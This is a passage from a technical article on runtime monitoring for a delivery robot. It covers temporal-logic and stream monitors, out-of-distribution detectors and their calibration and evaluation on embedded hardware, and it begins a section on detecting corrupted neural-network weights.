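| 2 | yes | no | unknown | 1 |
| 3 | yes | no | unknown | 2 |
| 4 | yes | no | unknown | 3 |
| 5 | yes | no | broken | 4 |
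| 6 | yes | yes | broken | 0 |

The detector first reports the person at step 2, so the brake command has to arrive by step 5. Until the command arrives or its deadline passes, the verdict is unknown. *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (Kenwright, Roop and colleagues, 2026) builds monitors with three verdicts: true, false and unknown. These monitors often reach true or false before the time window closes. In a simulated car-following test, the monitor confirmed one rule after seven ticks, although the rule could have stayed undecided for ten. But a monitor can confirm that a response is missing only when the window closes.

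In the reaction-time budget, the first report can arrive up to 300 ms after the person has come within 2 m, and the brake needs another 100 ms to take hold. If nothing intervenes, the command at step 6 starts to slow the robot after 800 ms, and the robot stops 5 cm from the person. If the microcontroller brakes as soon as the monitor reports the violation at step 5, braking starts after 700 ms, which uses up the whole reserve, and the robot stops with 20 cm to spare.

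Yamaguchi and colleagues describe an automatic way to turn a rule about the future into one about the past. The braking rule becomes "if a person was near three steps ago, a brake command has arrived since then". This is easy to compute, but the verdict still comes at step 5. The delay always equals the rule's horizon, the number of future steps it covers.

To act sooner, the engineers have to monitor a stricter condition. The microcontroller keeps a counter that rises by one whenever a result reports a person within 2 m and no brake command has arrived. Otherwise the counter returns to zero. When it reaches three, the microcontroller brakes. As a formula over past steps, the condition is:

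□ ¬H[0,2] (near ∧ ¬brake)

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and H ("historically") means "at each of these past steps". In the trace, the counter reaches three at step 4. Braking starts after about 600 ms, and the robot stops about 35 cm from the person. In normal operation, the driving program also brakes at step 4, after two more images confirm the person. The microcontroller should therefore wait a few milliseconds for that command before it acts.

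Unlike the original rule, the counter also keeps the robot from braking for a single false detection, which is the purpose of the confirmation step. But if the detector misses a real person in every third image, the counter never reaches three. Violations of the original rule are therefore worth recording too, even if the robot doesn't act on them.

### How close a rule is to being broken

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends temporal logic to measured quantities. It can also be used to calculate a margin, called robustness, which shows when a limit is getting close, as a true-or-false verdict can't. For the condition "x is at most c", the margin is c − x. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest. In an example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, a controller has to keep a signal at or below 1.1. One run satisfies the rule with a margin of +0.048,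 and another breaks it with a margin of −0.198.

For the freshness rule, the margin is 150 ms minus the greatest age of any detection. If that age rises from 112 ms in the morning to 142 ms in the afternoon, the margin falls from 38 ms to 8 ms. No alarm sounds, but an engineer who saw these figures would check the vents. The margin is harder to interpret when a rule combines different quantities, such as 0.1 m and 8 ms, because engineers must first convert them to a common scale to compare them.

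A rule can also hold with a comfortable margin when the behavior it requires was never tested. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a rule that requires a response within five time units after a request reaches a level of 3. In one run the request never rises above 2, so the rule holds with a margin of +1 even though the response was never tested. An extension of STL that separates inputs from outputs reveals this by giving the response an infinite margin. Similarly, the delivery robot can satisfy the braking rule with a faulty brake if it drives along an empty corridor all day.

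### Rules written as streams

Many useful checks need arithmetic, such as an average over the last five seconds, which plain temporal logic cannot express. Stream-based languages such as RTLola treat each signal as a sequence of values and define new sequences from it with equations, like the columns of a spreadsheet. *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (2020), by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, gives a three-line RTLola specification that counts, once per second, how many GPS readings arrived in the last two seconds and raises an alarm if there are fewer than ten.

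Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* that a monitor that runs only when data arrive cannot detect a frozen system, because it stops running when the data stop. The microcontroller therefore has to check the freshness rule on its own timer. In stream form, every 10 ms the microcontroller counts the new results from the last 150 ms and raises an alarm if the count is zero.

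A monitor doesn't have to store every event in a time window, even if the number of events has no upper limit. RTLola divides the window into equal intervals and keeps only a summary of each. For an average, the summary is a sum and a count. The freshness check needs 15 small counters, however many messages arrive. Summaries like these work for counts, sums, averages, minima and maxima, but not for an exact median, which requires the individual values.

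RTLola can also calculate before deployment how many past values each stream has to keep, so engineers know whether the monitor fits in the device's memory. The calculation gives no fixed limit when a rule creates a new set of streams for each object, as the tutorial does for every aircraft near a drone. A robot that tracked people this way in a crowded lobby could run out of memory, so engineers should limit the monitor to, for example, the five nearest people.

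### What a rule costs in memory

According to Hebballi and colleagues, a common way to monitor MTL in software is to keep a table with one row for each step of the horizon and one column for each operator. The memory and the time to process each new observation are therefore both proportional to the horizon times the size of the formula. Hebballi and colleagues add one step to the horizon for each operator, which gives the braking rule five rows and two columns, or ten cells.

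Long time limits and fine clocks make the table grow quickly. Suppose a rule requires the robot to stand still for 30 s after someone presses its stop button, with a few exceptions that bring the formula to five operators. With ticks of 1 ms, the table has about 150,000 cells, which at one byte each would fill more than half the memory of a microcontroller with 256 KB. Ticks of 10 ms reduce this to about 15 KB. A hand-written counter for the 30 s takes two bytes, but someone then has to show that it matches the rule.

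Rules with nested time windows can also take much longer to check. Kenwright and colleagues create a copy of the inner rule for every possible starting point in the outer windows. A rule with three nested operators needed 65 copies and took 207 ns per tick on a laptop, while the simplest rule took 7 ns. Even if the microcontroller were a thousand times slower than the laptop, the nested rule would take about 0.2 ms, or 2% of a 10 ms tick.

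A device that checks many rules can share work between them. For example, the freshness rule and the 300 ms braking requirement both depend on when the last new result arrived. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (Demir and Ulus, 2026) stores such intermediate results once and lays them out compactly in memory. With many rules, this was 6 to 12 times faster than running separate monitors.

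### Microcontroller, FPGA or dedicated chip

The simplest option for the delivery robot is to generate ordinary C code for its microcontroller. Copilot, which NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers, does this from a stream-based language. According to *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020), its monitors never allocate memory while running, and their running time is predictable. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. Each stream becomes a fixed-length array in which new values overwrite the oldest. The code contains no loops or recursion. At every step, it checks the conditions, calls a function for each alarm, and updates the arrays.

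A faulty monitor gives false confidence, so Scott and colleagues built a tool that proves that each monitor's C code behaves as its specification requires. While developing it, they found several errors in Copilot. In one, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. With this error, a monitor on the delivery robot that used the sign of the wheel speed would have treated a parked robot as moving forward.

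NASA's Langley Research Center flew monitors checked in this way on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof assumes that the C compiler is correct, and it covers only code compiled at the lowest optimization level. It shows only that both versions perform the same floating-point operations in the same order. The evidence that the Langley monitors stayed within their time and memory limits came from randomized tests and measurements.

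An FPGA can check rules without using the main processor's time. The tool R2U2 builds MTL monitors on FPGAs, including monitors for rules about the future. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that engineers have integrated both R2U2 and Copilot into aircraft. R2U2 can also run without an FPGA. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 version for embedded systems by Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, written in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors.

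RTLola has also flown in hardware form, as an FPGA monitor on superARTIS, an uncrewed aircraft of the German Aerospace Center, which *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes. The most detailed figures on resource use come from a drone specification that Baumeister and colleagues tested with simulated flight data. The specification checked the rate of GPS readings, compared the measured speed with the speed implied by the GPS positions, and detected hovering. The monitor used 3,685 lookup tables, the small memories that perform an FPGA's logic, about a fifth of those on a small chip. It took 4.28 µs per event and drew 0.121 W when idle and 1.620 W when processing. The prototype handled only whole numbers.

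The FPGA should use about 1 Wh per eight-hour shift, because a few hundred events per second would keep the circuit busy less than 1% of the time and its average power should be close to the idle figure. If it drew 1.620 W continuously, it would use 13 Wh, but the delivery robot has only 8 Wh to spare and its image monitor needs half of that. The robot already has a microcontroller that can check the same rules, so an FPGA makes sense only if it is on board for another reason or the events come too fast for software.

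FPGA circuits are slower and larger than the same circuits in dedicated silicon. Hebballi and colleagues designed a monitor in dedicated silicon that engineers can still reprogram after manufacture. It consists of identical processing elements that perform the logical operations, and queues that hold each verdict as true, false or "maybe" until it is certain. A compiler translates an MTL formula into settings for the elements, the queues and the connections between them. In a simulation of a small version, loading a new rule took 41 clock cycles. Verdicts arrived 8 cycles after the event for one rule and 11 for another.

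The largest version handles 16 basic propositions and time limits of up to 256 steps. In a 32 nm manufacturing process, it would occupy 0.55 mm², about 0.14% of a typical 400 mm² processor chip, and run at 1.25 GHz. These figures come from design software and the tests were simulations, so nobody has yet measured a real chip. The circuit has 16 processing elements and 16 queues. An "until" takes up to three elements, so the largest formula that fits depends on its operators.

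The time limit also restricts which rules the circuit can check at full speed. At 1.25 GHz, 256 steps last about 0.2 µs, which is long enough for rules about individual processor instructions, such as "this memory write follows that check", but not for a rule about braking within 300 ms. For the delivery robot, the circuit would have to receive one observation every 10 ms, so that 256 steps cover 2.56 s. It would then be idle almost all the time, and 2.56 s would still be too short for the 30 s rule.

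### What the rules take on trust

The proposition "near" means only that the detector reports a person, since nobody knows how to write "a person is present" as a formula over pixels. If the detector misses someone in a dark coat, "near" stays false, and the robot can hit the person without breaking the braking rule or any other. The published examples also take perception as given. Gautham and colleagues' braking system receives the distance to the most important object as an input, and the RTLola tutorial assumes that something else supplies the position and identity of every nearby aircraft.

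Rules can still catch some perception errors by comparing signals that should agree, as the drone monitor did with its two speeds. If the delivery robot had an ultrasonic distance sensor, a rule could require the detector to report something whenever the sensor measured an obstacle within 1 m. Another rule could flag cases where the detector reports a person 1.5 m ahead in one image and no person in the next, though it would miss people the detector never finds. Engineers need statistical methods to judge whether an image is too unfamiliar for the detector.

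Engineers in industry have struggled with the same gap. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Five had difficulty defining measures and limits for runtime checks. One asked which score would ensure a correct classification. Four could see only the model's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier would not reveal the details.

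In the interviews, an engineer working on automated driving also raised concerns about overhead. The engineer wanted monitors to be "very light" in memory and computation, perhaps running on a separate device, and worried that a second opinion would also reject correct detections. Both published comments on this subject come from that engineer, so they do not show how common the concern is. Another interviewee objected that safety had moved "from the model to the monitor", when it should depend on both.

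These engineers can use the STPA workflow to set some of the limits they lacked. The maximum age of a detection and the maximum delay before braking follow from the robot's speed and stopping distance, but the workflow doesn't establish what confidence score is high enough to trust that a corridor is empty.

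## Detecting inputs the model was not trained for

An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar. To detect these inputs, engineers use a program that computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The score tends to be higher the less the input resembles the training data.

*QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) distinguishes two ways an input can differ from the training data. Its content may be new, such as a mobility scooter in a corridor where the delivery robot has only encountered pedestrians, or familiar but degraded, for instance by a fogged lens. Degraded inputs are much harder to detect, and the model may still get many of them right.

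### How the scores work

The cheapest score is the model's own confidence. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score z for each class, and the softmax formula turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A monitor can flag an input when the network's highest class probability is low or its two highest are close together. The network has already computed these probabilities, so the check takes only a few extra operations. But ordinary training does not ensure low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Engineers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant chosen using familiar data. In one of Ghanathe and Wilton's tests, a model with this correction still had a median confidence of 0.99 on handwritten digits covered by artificial fog.

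Confidence is even less useful for a person detector. When the detector misses someone, it draws no box, so a monitor has no box confidence to check. The highest score anywhere in the image is low both when the detector misses someone and when the corridor is empty.

Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training data inside the network. A late layer might describe each image with 256 numbers, called features. Before deployment, engineers run the training images through the network and record, for each class, the average features μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how much the features vary and which of them vary together. In operation, the monitor takes the features f of the new image and computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

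d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The formula measures each deviation against the usual spread. A feature that is 2 above its average is unusual if it normally varies by 0.5, but not if it varies by 4. With 256 features, Σ⁻¹ has 65,536 entries and takes up 256 KB as 32-bit numbers. That is very little for a GPU module, but it would fill the working memory of a small microcontroller. Ignoring the correlations reduces it to 256 entries. The distance can only reflect differences that the features capture. If a person in a dark coat produces the same features as a dark wall, the detector misses the person and the distance stays small.

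An autoencoder is a separate network that avoids this dependence on the detector. Its encoder compresses an image into a few dozen numbers, and its decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. The monitor can use the rebuilding error as a score, because the network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder describes each of the compressed numbers by a mean μ and a variance σ², and training keeps these close to a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, used the distance from that curve, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as their score. For one compressed number it is:

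½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With σ = 0.9, a mean of 0.2 gives 0.03 and a mean of 3 gives 4.5. The monitor adds up the values for the compressed numbers that respond most to unfamiliar inputs. After training, it can compute this score without the decoder, but it still has to run the encoder, a second neural network, on every image it checks.

Ensembles are simple but need more storage and time than a single model. Engineers train several copies of a model from different random starting points and average their probabilities. On unfamiliar inputs the copies tend to disagree, which lowers the average confidence. On a microcontroller with 256 KB of storage, Ghanathe and Wilton found that a network that recognizes spoken commands took 161 ms to run, while an ensemble of two took 321 ms. An ensemble of two small image classifiers exceeded the chip's storage by 1.9 KB. A related method, Monte Carlo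 dropout, keeps one set of weights but runs the network several times with random parts switched off, so it saves storage but not time.

Early exits are extra output layers partway through a network. Averaging their outputs with the final one gives a kind of ensemble in a single run, and the shallow exits help because small networks are often less overconfident on degraded images. Ghanathe and Wilton compared networks of different depths on corrupted pictures. The deepest got 25% right, and its confidence was off by 43 percentage points on average, while a network half as deep got 21% right and was off by 25 points. But the exits need substantial layers of their own to be accurate, and adding them made the speech network take 376 ms, longer than the ensemble of two.

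Ghanathe and Wilton's method, QUTE, uses early exits only during training. Before each batch of training examples, it copies weights from the early exits into small extra output layers at the end of the network. After training, engineers remove the exits but keep the extra layers, and the device averages those layers' outputs. Running the speech network this way took 173 ms, 8% longer than the plain version.

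*SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) computes a score from a single run without extra classifiers. At each of two layers in the network, a tiny predictor uses a compressed summary of the previous layer to estimate the layer's outputs and their usual spread. The score is the average squared prediction error, with each error measured in units of the spread. If each layer's output were a linear function of the previous layer's output plus random noise, the score would be a Mahalanobis distance between the actual output and the output expected from the previous layer. The predictors take up a few tens of kilobytes and typically increase the arithmetic by less than 2%.

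### Choosing a threshold with conformal calibration

None of these scores comes with a natural threshold. Conformal calibration provides one by comparing each new score with the scores of n familiar images that the engineers have kept out of training. If k of them score at least as high as the new image, its p-value is:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

The monitor flags the image if p is at most the chosen false-alarm rate. In *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) calibrated one detector with 3,240 images. With that many calibration images and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor would flag a new image if at most 31 of the calibration images scored at least as high. With fewer than 99 calibration images, it could never flag an image at that rate.

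The method works with any score and does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. It guarantees that a familiar image has at most a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, provided that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order.

A robot's images rarely meet that condition. Consecutive images are nearly identical, and evening images come after morning ones. If the engineers calibrate the delivery robot on bright mornings, the monitor might flag a third of its ordinary images on a winter evening. The 3,240 calibration images also came from at most 20 drives around one 8-meter track, so they are far from independent. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average, and all the false alarms could occur in one sunlit corridor. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that gave every image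 a random score would meet the 1% limit but detect only 1% of unfamiliar images.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Most studies compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that usually scores familiar inputs higher falls below 0.5. When Ghanathe and Wilton used plain confidence to tell handwritten digits from pictures of clothing, the AUROC was 0.07, meaning that the digit classifier was more confident about the clothing in about 93% of digit-clothing pairs.

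AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including those too high for use on any robot. For example, two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.90. The first scores 90% of unfamiliar images above every familiar image, and the other 10% below every familiar image. The second scores every unfamiliar image above 90% of the familiar ones but below the remaining 10%, which might be ordinary images with glare. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first detects 90% of unfamiliar images and the second detects none.

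Real scores usually lie between these extremes. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 detects 30% of unfamiliar images at a 1% false-alarm rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.95 detects 50%.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for the delivery robot. With 288,000 images per shift, the monitor would raise about 2,880 false alarms, or one every ten seconds. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor detects half of these, it raises 144 correct flags per shift, and about 95% of all its flags are false. The robot can't stop for every flag, so it needs a rule for combining flags over time. Engineers choosing a detector should compare detection rates at the false-alarm rate they can accept, and use AUROC only if nothing else is available.

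### The Duckietown robots

Yuhas, Easwaran and others at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore ran some of the earliest tests of these detectors on a moving robot with a small computer. They used Duckietown, an inexpensive teaching platform in which palm-sized robots drive along model roads.

In the 2021 experiment, the robot ran a variational autoencoder on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, without a GPU. A conventional program steered the robot along the lane, and the autoencoder stopped the motors if an image looked unlike its training images. Those images showed clear roads, so any obstacle should trigger a stop. The team placed an obstacle 70 cm ahead and let the robot drive towards it, ten times with each of four obstacles. The robot stopped in time in 35 of the 40 runs and hit the obstacle in the other five.

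In all five collisions, the robot had photographed the obstacle before the impact and the image scored above the threshold, but the result came too late. The detector's median run time was 542 ms, and its last two runs before each collision took between 0.62 and 1.33 s. The operating system did not guarantee when it would run the detector. Yuhas and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold or slowing the robot. The delivery robot can detect people within 2 m, and at its speed it would travel that entire distance during a 1.33 s detector run.

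The threshold was already low, at the 80th percentile of familiar scores, so about one familiar image in five would raise a false alarm. Every run had an obstacle, so the experiment can't show how many of the 35 stops were caused by chance false alarms rather than by the obstacle.

The 2022 design method searches for faster versions of a detector. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far, varies how the program prepares the images, such as their size and whether they are in color. The engineers then quantize the best candidates and try different ways of dividing the work among programs. For the autoencoder, the method cut response time by 37.5% and reduced AUROC by 3.5%. A second detector uses optical flow, the apparent motion between images, to find moving things such as falling snow. The method cut its response time by 51.2% and reduced its AUROC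 by 0.7%.

A small drop in AUROC can correspond to a larger drop in the detection rate. Shrinking the autoencoder's input from 224-by-224 color images to 29-by-29 gray ones lowered its combined AUROC for rain and unusual brightness from 0.831 to 0.802, a loss of 3.5%. If the scores followed the two bell curves, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate would fall from about 17% to 13%, or by more than a fifth. The combined figure was necessary because a detector could do well on one problem and fail on the other. One version with 26-by-26 color images had an AUROC of 0.823 for brightness but 0.5, no better than guessing, for rain. However, one smaller version, with 86-by-86 gray images and 8-bit numbers, scored 0.834, slightly better than the original.

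Yuhas and colleagues also had to redesign the autoencoder for one of their chips, the Coral accelerator, because it does not support an activation function called leaky ReLU. The chip does support ordinary ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. But the encoder had to output the logarithm of each variance, which is negative whenever the variance is below 1. They changed the network to output the variance itself, which is never negative. The new version separated the causes of unfamiliarity, such as rain and brightness, more cleanly than the original.

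In *Demo Abstract*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) ran an optical-flow detector on a Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory, together with a lane follower and a neural network that recognizes rubber ducks. They dropped confetti in front of the robot to imitate snow, and the detector stopped the robot. The detector took 53 ms on average when running alone. With all three programs running, its observed response time stayed below 800 ms, though this is not a guaranteed bound. The lane follower still met its deadlines, but the duck-recognition network became drastically slower, probably because the memory was full and the operating system kept swapping the network's data out.

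The duck detector in the demonstration only drew boxes on a screen, so its delays did no harm, but the delivery robot's person detector triggers the brake. A similar monitor on the robot would slightly exceed its 50 ms allowance even when running alone, and an 800 ms delay would exceed the entire reaction-time budget.

### Uncertainty estimates on microcontrollers

The more recent methods QUTE, TCUQ and SNAP-UQ are for much smaller chips, on which a second network rarely fits. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, take advantage of the fact that a device usually processes a stream of similar inputs. If its answers suddenly start to jump around, something is probably wrong. TCUQ keeps the network's outputs for the last 16 images or 20 sound clips and compares the current output with those one, two and four steps earlier. It combines four signals:

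U = σ(w₁D + w₂(1 − S) + w₃(1 − c) + w₄m + b)

D measures how much the class probabilities have changed, S how similar the features are, c how often the predicted class is the same, and m how low the current confidence is. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Engineers fit the weights w and the constant b beforehand on labeled examples, so that U predicts whether the answer is wrong.

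The table shows results on the model of microcontroller that Ghanathe and Wilton used. The QUTE row comes from their paper, and the other rows come from the TCUQ paper. The AUROC figures are for spoken commands and measure how well each method tells right answers from wrong ones ("errors") and known words from unknown ones ("new words").

| Method | Speech network | Image network | AUROC, errors | AUROC, new words |
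|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 85 KB, 160 ms | 188 KB, 291 ms | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ensemble | 112 KB, 296 ms | does not fit | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Early exits | 158 KB, 352 ms | does not fit | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| QUTE | 93 KB, 173 ms | 201 KB, 298 ms | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| TCUQ | 93 KB, 169 ms | 201 KB, 298 ms | 0.92 | 0.91 |

On this task, all the methods barely improve on plain confidence. The gains are larger for handwritten digits, where TCUQ raises the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.75 to 0.88 and for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.07 to 0.84. On the larger of the study's two microcontrollers, TCUQ needed about 3 KB more working memory than the plain network.

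The TCUQ measurements need independent confirmation. For the image network on the larger chip, one table gives 59.5 ms and another 8.9 ms. The AUROC scores of all six comparison methods are identical to those Ghanathe and Wilton published a year earlier, so they are probably not new measurements. QUTE itself is missing from the comparison. The examples used to fit the weights contained the same kinds of corruption as the test, so the results don't show how TCUQ would handle an unforeseen kind.

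TCUQ's threshold is a bigger concern for safety. The method continuously adjusts it so that about 10% of all inputs so far score above it. Even when the inputs are normal, it would flag roughly one of the delivery robot's images every second. If the lens gradually gets dirty, the threshold rises with the scores. A second mechanism limits the device to rejecting, by default, 15% of its answers in the long run. If the camera fails for an hour, the device would therefore start accepting bad answers again. That may be reasonable for a voice-controlled lamp, but a robot that relies on the monitor to avoid people needs a fixed threshold.

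SNAP-UQ, by largely the same team, scores slightly higher than QUTE in its own comparison, which doesn't include TCUQ. Its AUROC for detecting errors on spoken commands is 0.94. The paper also reports that the speech network ran faster on the smaller chip with SNAP-UQ (113 ms) than without it (170 ms). SNAP-UQ adds computation, so it can't have caused the speedup itself. The two programs also differed in other ways, including how the compiler had merged operations, so the comparison doesn't show how much time SNAP-UQ adds.

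Lamaakal and colleagues also tested gradual failures by feeding the networks increasingly corrupted inputs and measuring how long each method took to detect that accuracy had dropped. For handwritten digits, the median delay was 24 inputs with SNAP-UQ and 42 with plain confidence. At ten images a second, 24 inputs take 2.4 s, during which the delivery robot would roll 3.6 m. That delay is short enough for detecting a lens that is slowly getting dirty, but much too long for braking for a person.

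### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

The main reason to look for unfamiliar inputs is that no monitor can measure the model's accuracy directly during operation, when a robot has no correct answers to compare its model's outputs with. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues) therefore proposes detecting unfamiliar data instead. It argues that models often fail when conditions change, as when a system for finding bowel polyps missed more of them at a different hospital or under different lighting. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, also describes changes in the data as a common substitute for accuracy.

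The substitute is also easy to test. According to Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues, it may be enough to check that the monitor recognizes artificially altered data. But this only shows that the monitor detects alterations, not whether they cause errors.

Many unfamiliar inputs are harmless, and many errors occur on familiar ones. The delivery robot can safely pass a Christmas tree, even if its training images contained none, as long as it still detects the people beside it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and that the robot's object detector gets 40 of those wrong and 198 (2%) of the other 9,900. A monitor that flagged exactly the 100 unfamiliar images would catch only 40 of the 238 errors, about 17%, and 60 of its flags would be unnecessary.

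Ghanathe and Wilton's results show that detecting unfamiliar inputs can conflict with detecting wrong answers. Generalized ODIN, which was developed specifically for unfamiliar inputs, had the highest AUROC of the seven methods, 0.95, at separating ordinary pictures from photos of house numbers. But it tied for last at separating right answers from wrong ones, with 0.83, just below plain confidence. They also point to recent work on failure detection, which aims to reject wrong answers on familiar inputs as well as unfamiliar inputs.

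Critics of using unfamiliar inputs as a substitute for errors would rather predict errors directly. Engineers can collect cases in which the detector was right or wrong and fit a small model to tell them apart, as TCUQ does with its four signals. They could also predict only the errors that matter for safety. Missing a person 10 m away is not yet dangerous, but missing one 1.5 m away is. The small model would then predict whether the robot will fail to stop in time for a person, a condition taken directly from hazard H-1.

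An error predictor needs more examples of mistakes than are easily collected. In the earlier test, the original person detector made mistakes on 20 of 500 low-light images, too few to train a reliable predictor, and mistakes that lead to a near-collision are rarer still. Simulation can supply more examples, but only of the kinds its designers thought of. An error predictor is also a learned model, so it can fail on inputs unlike its training data.

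Predicting errors is the better goal wherever engineers have enough recorded failures, because errors are what put people at risk. An unfamiliarity score is still a useful backup for situations nobody has recorded. Either way, engineers should judge the monitor by the share of missed people it flags in time, at a false-alarm rate acceptable for the robot.

### Choosing a detector

For the delivery robot, the feature distance is a good first choice. The person detector has already computed the features, so the score should take about a millisecond and leave most of the 50 ms unused. The score can miss changes that the detector's features don't capture, so the engineers could add a small autoencoder that checks every fifth image for slow changes such as a dirty lens. The times in the table are for one input. The figures for the feature distance are estimates, and the others come from the studies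 above.

| Device | Time to spare | Detector to try first | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | Almost none | Plain confidence | A few operations | Can be high on unfamiliar inputs |
| Microcontroller | 2–16% of the model's running time | QUTE | Up to 14 KB of storage | Tested only on small benchmark tasks |
| Microcontroller with a steady stream of inputs | 2–12% of the model's running time | TCUQ's score with a fixed threshold | Up to 13 KB of storage, plus memory for recent outputs | Contradictory timing measurements |
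| Embedded GPU module | About 1 ms | Feature distance | About 256 KB per covariance matrix for 256 features | Shares the model's blind spots |
| Embedded GPU module | 50 ms or more, with memory free | Small autoencoder or optical-flow detector | A second network; 53 ms alone, up to 800 ms on a busy board | Late results |
| Dedicated accelerator | Enough for a second network and the data transfer | 8-bit autoencoder | Redesign if the chip lacks an operation | Conversion can break the score |
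| Any device with ample storage | At least the model's full running time again | Ensemble | One more run and set of weights per added model | Rarely fits on small chips |

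## Detecting corrupted weights and computations

A monitor that examines only the camera image cannot detect that the chip has damaged the model. The disturbed USB accelerator in the earlier experiment often kept returning results as usual, sometimes the same answer for every image. The cause may be a flipped bit in a stored weight, which affects every result until the robot reloads the model, or an arithmetic error, which normally spoils one result. Engineers can check the weights, check the arithmetic, restrict the numbers inside the network or monitor how the network behaves.

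| Protection | Detects or contains | Misses | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums on stored weights | Any changed weight, harmful or not | Errors in the arithmetic | Until the next check | About 0.1% more storage, some memory traffic |
| Duplicated execution | Arithmetic errors in one copy | A wrong weight that both copies read | At most one run | A second circuit, or 70–100% more time |
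| Checksums on matrix products | Arithmetic errors, and changed weights if the reference sums are older | Small errors in floating-point numbers | Within the same run | Often under 1% more arithmetic, plus memory traffic |
| Limits on activation values | Huge floating-point values | Most errors in 8-bit networks | None | One comparison per value |
| Watching behavior | Damage that shifts the monitored statistics | Damage that leaves them normal | One or more runs | Collecting the statistics |

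### Checking the stored weights

A checksum is a short number computed from a block of data. Engineers compute one for each block of weights before deployment, and the device later recomputes the checksums and compares them with the stored values. Suppose the delivery robot's detector has 10 million 8-bit weights in 2,500 blocks of 4,000 bytes. At four bytes per checksum, the stored values take up 10 KB. If the main processor checks 250 blocks after each image, it checks the whole model once a second. A common type of checksum, the cyclic redundancy check, always detects a single flipped bit in a block and misses random damage to a block about once in four billion cases. After a mismatch, the robot has to reload only the block that failed.

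The check has to read the copy of the weights that the chip uses. A plug-in accelerator may keep its own copy, and if that copy is damaged, the one in the robot's main memory could still pass the check.

The robot can roll 1.5 m before the check reaches a damaged block. A circuit in the accelerator can avoid this delay by checking weights as they load. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, designed one that stores its check bits in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, so it needs no extra memory, whereas a conventional checker would need 1.22 MB for the image classifier ResNet-18. The circuit detects every single-bit flip, takes up 0.41% more area and never delays the accelerator, according to design software.

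SANAI can also correct errors. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal even when 12% of the bits in the protected layers had flipped. But the tests covered only cases where the layers holding the check bits had no errors, and real faults can occur in any layer. Hiding the check bits changes the weights slightly, so engineers have to hide them before comparing the converted model with the original.

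### Running the computation twice

In lockstep execution, two processors run the same instructions while a circuit compares their results. Duplicating a whole neural-network accelerator takes a lot of extra hardware, so some designs let engineers switch the protection on and off. *RedMulE-FT* (2025) describes a matrix multiplier that is 25.2% larger with full protection and runs at half speed when the protection is on. It restarts the computation if it detects a fault. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) reports about 15% more area for a small accelerator and 70–90% more time in protected mode.

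On such an accelerator, the robot's detector would take 170–190 ms per image instead of 100 ms, so by the earlier speed formula the robot would have to slow from 1.5 to about 1.3 m/s. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) uses spare time on an FPGA board's ordinary processor instead of a second circuit, and reports lower energy use and area than duplication. The robot's main processor has little spare time, though, because it already runs the image monitor.

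Duplication does not help if both copies read the same damaged weight, because they then produce the same wrong answer. Duplication makes more sense for the robot's microcontroller, whose program is so short that running it twice takes almost no extra computation.

### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a network's work consists of multiplying a matrix of inputs, A, by a matrix of weights, B. Algorithm-based fault tolerance checks the product C without repeating the multiplication. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, gives the rule, in which e is a column of ones:

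C e = A (B e)

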